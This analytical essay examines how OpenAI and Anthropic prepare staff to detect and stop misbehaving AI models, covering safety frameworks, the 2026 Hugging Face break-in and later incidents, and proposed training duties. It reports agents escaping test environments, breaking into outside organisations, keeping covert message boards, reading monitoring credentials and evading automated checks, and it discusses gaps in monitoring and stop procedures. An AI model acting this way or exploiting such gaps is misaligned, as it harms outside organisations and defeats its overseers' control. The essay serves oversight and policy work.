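### Two documents at each company

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework for legal compliance and another for their own approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps for the European code. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 in December 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026).

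The split matters because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its "own frontier AI framework". A promise to run drills is probably easier to enforce if it appears in the compliance document than in the voluntary one. The voluntary one may still have some legal weight. Kodama and Chen suggest that breaking a published safety policy or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could count as noncompliance. OpenAI has also written that its two frameworks together describe its practices, which lawyers could cite to argue that the voluntary one has legal weight.

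The table compares OpenAI's compliance document, in its May 2026 edition, with version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which took effect on 8 July.

| | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | "Regular training", listed under insider threats | No commitment |
| Drills | No commitment | No commitment |
| Reporting by staff | Employees can escalate possible incidents | Staff can report breaches anonymously or by name |
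| Publishing a change | Within 30 days after a material update | On or before the effective date |
| Who checks | Legal and compliance reviews, and a yearly assessment by OpenAI | Internal reviews, and an outside review about once a year |

OpenAI's document mentions training only once, between the screening of personnel and the monitoring of unusual activity, so the training is probably about spying and leaks. An engineer could complete it without learning what to do about an agent that is probing the network. Yet OpenAI relies on staff to notice trouble, since the same document lists "employee escalation" among the ways that incidents come to light. The details are in OpenAI's incident response plan, which may also cover training. Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations and ask for a summary of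 a model's test results.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, committed the company to incident exercises and to regular, mandatory security training for all employees. Version 3.4 contains neither commitment. Anthropic may well still do both, and other company documents may require them, but outsiders can no longer cite the policy when asking for the results.

The policy now has stronger rules on reporting breaches. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and staff could take complaints about the officer to the board. Staff can now choose between recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It gave staff its expanded reporting policy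 in February 2026, before publishing it on 24 March.

Anthropic also commits to telling staff about risk. Every full-time employee receives its safety roadmap, a list of public goals. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were due to see the company's Risk Reports without redactions. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a version with as few redactions as possible. Anthropic made the change because it thinks some of the material is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. The reports describe what could go wrong, but they are not meant to teach staff how to respond when it does.

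The commitment to give notice of changes has become slightly weaker. Under version 2.2, the company promised to update the public text before a change took effect, whereas version 3.4 allows it to publish on the day itself. This hardly matters for a reworded capability threshold, but if a change gave an engineer a new duty, same-day publication would leave her no time to learn it unless the company had told her separately. The text may have changed again since version 3.4, as the *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, lists a version dated 14 August.

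The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments and explicitly excludes outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that every report reached the board on time without asking whether anyone can stop a training run. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The extension may have been sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can always return to compliance by loosening them, so an outsider should read the change log alongside the review.

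Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. In December 2025, METR compared the framework's third version with the policies of eleven other developers. Google's includes conditions for halting deployment and development, as well as provisions for accountability and policy updates. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development, and a halt requires someone who knows how to carry it out and is allowed to. But staff training isn't among the nine elements METR compared, so the comparison doesn't show which companies prepare staff to carry out a halt.

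Stelling and colleagues looked at governance more closely, scoring the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. On governance the median was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in the four areas they examined. Better governance therefore doesn't seem to require a scientific advance, because other companies have already written down most of what is missing. The scores measure documents, not behaviour, so a company could train its people well without its framework mentioning the training. The scores also predate the rewrites of 2026.

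### Whether the law should require training

SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable, which gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to monthly drills and misses one may face a penalty, while a competitor that made no such commitment can't be penalised for skipping them. Stelling and colleagues found many frameworks full of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and commitments worded that way are hard to break. A duty that applied to every large developer would remove the disadvantage of making specific promises. It would also still apply after a company rewrote its framework, whereas Anthropic's commitment to exercises was lost in a rewrite.

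Other industries also had to be compelled, as American aviation was with crew training. The drills would take AI developers little time. If 240 on-call staff each spent five minutes a month stopping a practice run, they would spend 20 hours a month in total. Writing and checking the drills would take longer, but a company that spends heavily on a single training run can afford to pay staff to do it.

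The usual objection to specifying staff training by statute is that technology changes faster than law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that regulators should be able to update rules as AI advances. Anthropic's own policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of them came 27 days after the previous version. California gives developers 30 days to publish a revision to their legally required framework, so a developer revising at that pace could replace a version before it had to publish it. A statute that listed what staff must learn would quickly go out of date.

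This is a good argument against putting a syllabus in a statute, but a much weaker one against a duty to train people in whatever the current procedure is. The American chemical-plant rule has worked that way since 1992. It requires training in the employer's own procedures, so it doesn't have to mention particular chemical reactions. Anthropic's revisions also changed little for operators. They dealt with capability thresholds, reports and outside reviewers, and none of them changed how an engineer would stop a run.

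The more serious objection is that companies will train staff only to have a record of it. A legal duty makes companies prove that they trained people, and the easiest way to do that is to show staff a slide deck and have them click to confirm they saw it. Bayer had been subject to the chemical-plant rule for 16 years before the explosion in West Virginia, and its team still approved a start-up with operators who were guessing. Robson and colleagues found that training in general changed behaviour but had roughly no effect on injuries. A bad rule could even do harm by taking up hours that a company would otherwise have spent on a proper drill.

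Lawmakers could reduce this problem by asking for a performance instead of a course. Such a duty might read:

> No one may be on call for a covered training run or model until they have carried out the current stop procedure within its time limit, using the controls they would use on call. The developer must keep a record of how long it took and show it to an inspector on request.

This wording mentions no technology that could go out of date, and it is harder to satisfy with a slide presentation. An inspector could check compliance without understanding the model, by picking a name from that night's roster, asking for a practice alert and timing the response. Companies could still cheat by warning people or by making the practice run easier to stop than the real one, so some inspections would have to be unannounced.

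The duty would not have settled the question OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June, when they advised that the run could continue. People get better at such judgements by practising on doubtful cases, including false alarms where the right answer is to carry on. A statute can require a company to hold these exercises, but it can't easily specify good ones, because the next case will probably look different from the last. Designing them would still depend on people inside the company who know how its models misbehave.

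## How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their procedures in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the environments built to contain them, and some got into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had staff who could spot misbehaving models that spring, and one team saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before the company connected its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. Both companies then changed their procedures while their models were being trained and used, so the people on call had to learn the new rules while working under them.

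### What OpenAI's staff knew from May to July

The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in late May also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of incident response still didn't see the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats that team's discovery as the point at which OpenAI knew.

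The problem seems to have been that nobody had told the team which sightings to report or to whom. They had already noticed the behaviour, so training them to recognise it would have added little. OpenAI's August plan supports this reading because it includes a protocol for escalating misbehaviour that employees notice themselves. Alternatively, the team may have told someone who didn't pass it on, in which case that person lacked the instruction.

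The delay was harmful because the models were still learning. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. The agents that started a new message board in July had been in training while the first board was open. Unwanted behaviour may get stronger during a training run, whereas a fault in a finished product usually stays the same. Reports about a model in training therefore have to reach a manager within hours or days.

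A missing instruction, skill or authority could explain the on-call advice of 27 June, but the staff apparently also didn't know that colleagues had seen the message board a month earlier, or that agents had taken control of the package server on 26 June. Responders discovered the takeover only on 5 July. Probing is easier to tolerate when it looks new and isolated than when staff know it has been happening for a month. A shared log of odd behaviour would have revealed the earlier sighting if the procedure had required staff to search it before advising that a run could continue.

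Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders took the server offline the same day. So somebody on duty that holiday weekend had the authority to shut down a shared service. OpenAI made repairs over two days and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The missed step here was the restart, most likely because people didn't recognise what kind of problem they had. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the later break-in mainly as a security issue. If responders saw the outage the same way, they would have fixed the server and considered the matter closed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the repair also wiped the message board, but agents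 soon built another. A restart needs its own readiness gate, and one condition should be that somebody can explain why the agents attacked the server and what will stop them from trying again.

OpenAI detected nothing more until 19 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The failure lay in the monitoring, since no operator ignored an alert in those days. People might have done better than the software if somebody had asked them to look. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated checks but put less effort into avoiding humans.

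The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Within 2 hours and 40 minutes, agents were reading stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They were still active after 4 hours and 47 minutes. In the first hours of 20 July, responders began removing the agents' accounts and programs. That day they linked the activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and blocked the test from running. If the alert had paged someone under the later 30-minute rule, that person would have had to pause the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the credentials. Because responders were short of time, a faster procedure could have helped even without more information.

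It also took several attempts to stop everything, which shows that an order to stop a model is of limited use without a complete list of where it is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic.

The summer's three alerts came on a Saturday and two Sundays. That is too few to establish a pattern, but it suggests that OpenAI should hold its drills on weekends.

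### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced the rule on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Software monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity.

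Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the procedures "call for" the pause, which is slightly firmer than OpenAI's own "expected to". The company's report of 26 August adds that paged responders have the option to end the experiments concerned, and this authority matters more to an engineer at night than how firmly the pause is worded.

The procedure is less clear about who decides, because the system pages three teams. If the research team is sure that an alert is false but the security engineer isn't, the published wording doesn't specify whether the researchers can clear the alert or the engineer's doubt is enough to require a pause. The researchers may know the model best, but they also lose the most from stopping it. OpenAI could settle this by adding a rule that any one team may pause the activity and all three must agree to let it continue.

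OpenAI requires the monitoring behind the rule for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Before the summer, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

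As published, the rule applies to alerts from this new monitoring system. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a separate cybersecurity tool, and the warning in May came from people. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity too, but the rule would be safer if it didn't depend on the system doing so. The same 30-minute period could also start when any employee reports a suspected breach, whatever the software has found.

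The time limit also starts only once the software detects something. As Fortune points out, researchers have shown that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its aims accurately. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Nobody receives a page if a model still hides them and the other detectors miss the problem too.

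How long the rule survives in practice will depend on false alarms. Suppose the system sends one such page a day, and the teams can clear four out of five within the time limit. The rule then causes about six pauses a month, some for harmless activity. Researchers will ask for exceptions, and some requests will be reasonable. Staff need to practise clearing alerts as well as stopping runs, because a team that can quickly recognise a false alert will face less pressure to weaken the rule.

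### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

OpenAI's report of 26 August lists several changes to its incident response plan, most of which it had not yet made. The company was developing severity levels that would specify which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond to each. It said it would name more specifically which teams must take part and clarify *decision rights*, the written assignment of who may take a decision without asking anyone else. These rights cover pausing or ending activity, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a return to normal.

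That list should include restarting as well as stopping. A company can reasonably let many people stop work because stopping is urgent. Restarting rarely is, so the person who approves it should first have to find out what each team knows. On 6 July, that person would have had to ask the team that saw the message board in May.

OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold over the summer and kept it there until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The hold ended two days after OpenAI had described the severity levels and decision rights as unfinished. OpenAI may have completed them in those two days, or decided that the 30-minute rule was good enough in the meantime. An interim rule can be a sensible choice because it is easy for the person on call to follow. If OpenAI relied on that rule, though, someone should have recorded the choice as a waiver,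 with a deadline for the missing parts. An outsider assessing OpenAI could ask to see that record.

According to the same report, OpenAI was building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page, for example because the engineer slept through it. It was also building a tool to find and halt tests anywhere in the company. That tool would have helped in July, when one version of the model was still running after staff had reported a complete shutdown.

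### The test on 20 September

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced the rule, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. IT之家 reported that the halt lasted 11 days.

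An outsider needs two times to judge the rule: how long the model had access before an alert went out, and how long people then took to act. IT之家 reports neither, only the length of the halt and the 35 seconds that OpenAI's shutdown control takes once someone has given the order. If the alert took three hours, the monitoring needs work, but if staff took three hours to act on it, they need practice or clearer authority.

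Press accounts also differ on why OpenAI paused its other models. Press Trust of India links the wider pause to the 20 September incident. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to earlier incidents over the summer. If the Associated Press is right, the wider pause would be weaker evidence about the new rule, because executives would have been responding to old events and the publicity around them.

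Even if the first explanation is correct, stopping one run is a different decision from halting all the company's leading models for 11 days. Paged staff can make the first decision under the 30-minute rule, but executives almost certainly made the second. The halt shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept a large cost, but it is little evidence of whether a security engineer could have stopped the first run on a Sunday without phoning one of them.

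One event can't establish that a procedure is reliable. By the same calculation as for drills, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. But one success should still make an outsider more confident. Suppose she had thought OpenAI equally likely to have a good procedure, which leads to a stop 95% of the time, or a poor one, which does so 40% of the time. After one stop, she should raise the chance that it has the good one from 50% to about 70% (0.95 ÷ 1.35).

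She should probably move less than that, because September was unusual. Everyone at OpenAI knew about Hugging Face, and several states were investigating. Staff might have stopped the run that month under almost any rule, or none. A better test will come when a year has passed without an incident and a run is two days from finishing. Outsiders also hear only about escapes that somebody noticed, so a count of successful stops will always leave out cases where no alert went off.

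### From guidelines to stages

On 28 September, apparently while the pause was still in effect, OpenAI published its first guidelines on the safety documentation it wants for frontier training runs. Their three parts cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents.

Evidence about staff would fit naturally in the operational part. A useful document would include the roster, the latest drill times and the names of people authorized to stop the run. A document that only described the procedure would repeat the mistake in Bayer's review, which recorded that operating procedures were adequate although the operators had only an unsigned draft.

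OpenAI's post of 18 November then organised its protections by stage. According to IT之家, OpenAI is introducing safety cases that require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a run now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

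On 27 June staff had to judge whether a test could continue. With an automatic stop, the person on call must instead judge whether a halted run can restart. This is safer because the run stays off while they hesitate. But their training has to change too, because practising only how to stop a run doesn't prepare them to decide what evidence would justify a restart. Staff will also come under pressure to restart quickly, especially after several false alarms.

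Once a model is in internal use, many ordinary employees become operators too, although they have never been on call and may not see themselves as responsible for safety. They need shorter instructions than the response teams do, perhaps only what they are not allowed to connect to the model and whom to call if it does something unexpected.

The table gives the status of each change when OpenAI announced it.

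| Change | Status when announced |
|---|---|
| Pause if the paged teams can't clear an alert within 30 minutes | In force, 18 August |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools | Required for the most capable models, 18 August; OpenAI was still extending coverage on 26 August |
| Severity levels for escalation | Under way, 26 August |
| Clearer decision rights and team responsibilities | Planned, 26 August |
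| Automatic end to a test if nobody answers the page | Under way, 26 August |
| A tool to halt tests across the company | Under way, 26 August; OpenAI introduced its Control Room system on 9 November |
| A framework for safety documentation | Under way, 28 September |
| Full safety cases for training | An aspiration, 28 September |
| Automatic stop when a model reaches the internet | In force, 18 November |

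OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room as a way to both track and stop AI workloads. The tracking may be more useful, given the version that staff overlooked in July. IT之家 explains that the stop control sits in the shared system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build one into each experiment. An engineer therefore has only one control to learn and can practise on any small run.

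The first changes to take effect mostly involve software or a simple default. Changes that shift power between teams were still only planned on 26 August. This may be partly because they are harder to agree on, but if its executives are willing to decide, a company can take just an afternoon to write down who may restart a test.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began a review of its own tests. It found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest break-in had therefore gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July.

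Anthropic found and reported the incidents within a week of starting to look. The evidence was presumably in its records all along, and the timing suggests that another company's accident prompted the search. The failure was in deciding who should review finished tests and how often. It came before an on-call engineer could have made a mistake, so retraining her would not have helped.

Such checks need not take much time. A test that is meant to be sealed should have no contact with outside machines, so a script can search every network log for such contact, and a person has to read only the entries it finds. This is much more reliable than reading a random sample. It works only if the logs are recorded outside the test environment, because otherwise the same misconfiguration could affect both the test and its records.

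Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Either it happened before the review and the review missed it, or it happened afterwards and the changes Anthropic had made by then were not enough to prevent it. These problems need different fixes, so an incident's date can be more useful to an outsider than its severity.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. The halt ended the immediate danger and gave staff time to learn something new before the tests resumed. Training records and drills from those weeks would show whether they did. Anthropic also introduced new requirements for outside testers, which raises a problem that a company doesn't have with its own employees.

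### Getting a procedure to a contractor's staff

A developer can instruct its own engineers directly, but it can usually instruct a testing contractor's engineers only through their employer. The developer puts the requirement in a contract, and a manager at the contractor signs it and has to turn the requirement into an instruction. A team leader then has to explain the instruction to the engineers, who may never see the developer's document but have to remember the instruction when a model does something strange.

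If a developer uses six testing firms with eight testers each, and the instruction gets through each of three handovers 90% of the time, it reaches about 73% of the testers (0.9³). That leaves 13 of the 48 without it. The developer may still have six signed contracts and believe everyone is covered. English hospitals lost safety alerts in much the same way.

The developer can shorten the route by sending the instruction directly to each tester and keeping a list of the testers' names. The testing firm should agree to this in the contract, because otherwise its staff may get conflicting instructions from the two organisations. American chemical plants already have a similar duty to their contractors' workers.

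A tester also needs a stop control that works from her own equipment, and permission to use it without asking the developer. Without that permission, she may hesitate to stop a client's expensive test. Her employer may hesitate too if it is paid only for completed tests, so the contract should guarantee full payment for any test that a tester stops in good faith. The contract should also allow her to phone the developer's on-call team directly, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise leave her unsure whom she may tell.

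When a developer and a testing firm share the work, each may assume that the other has sealed the test environment, and each may have a form on which someone ticked the box. The remedy is for one named person to try to reach an outside machine from inside the environment before each test. If the attempt succeeds, the test doesn't start. This check takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on either company's paperwork.

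The developer can then require testers to complete the same sign-off as its own staff, including the practice stop. High turnover makes this more important, because a firm may replace half its testers between one model and the next. The developer should therefore base its coverage figure on the named people running next week's test, rather than on the firms that have accepted the terms.

### California's lawsuit

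California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out his allegations against OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced its outside assessors. He said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro, and he blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims.

The number 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of what was counted. It could include both serious intrusions and brief, harmless contacts with the internet. OpenAI has also searched millions of past model runs for misbehaviour, and more searching will turn up more cases. To judge the staff's readiness, it would be more useful to know how many of the 80 somebody noticed at the time, and how long each of those continued afterwards.

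OpenAI's published account of its conduct is very different, although it comes from a general statement rather than an answer to the suit. In an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises, OpenAI cites the September pause as a decision it made for safety despite a real competitive disadvantage. It says it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

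The pause is evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts speed first. But it came after the break-in had become public and states had begun to investigate, whereas the on-call staff gave their advice in June without that scrutiny. Bonta could therefore be right about the company's culture in June even if OpenAI is right about its conduct in September.

By late August, Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, The Next Web reports. European regulators may have a weaker legal basis for acting. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only.

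Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would help explain the models' behaviour but would not include the discussion among the people on call. In a lawsuit, lawyers can investigate that discussion by demanding internal messages and questioning staff under oath. They could ask the responders of 27 June what instructions they had, what they thought they were looking at, and whether they believed they were allowed to stop the run.
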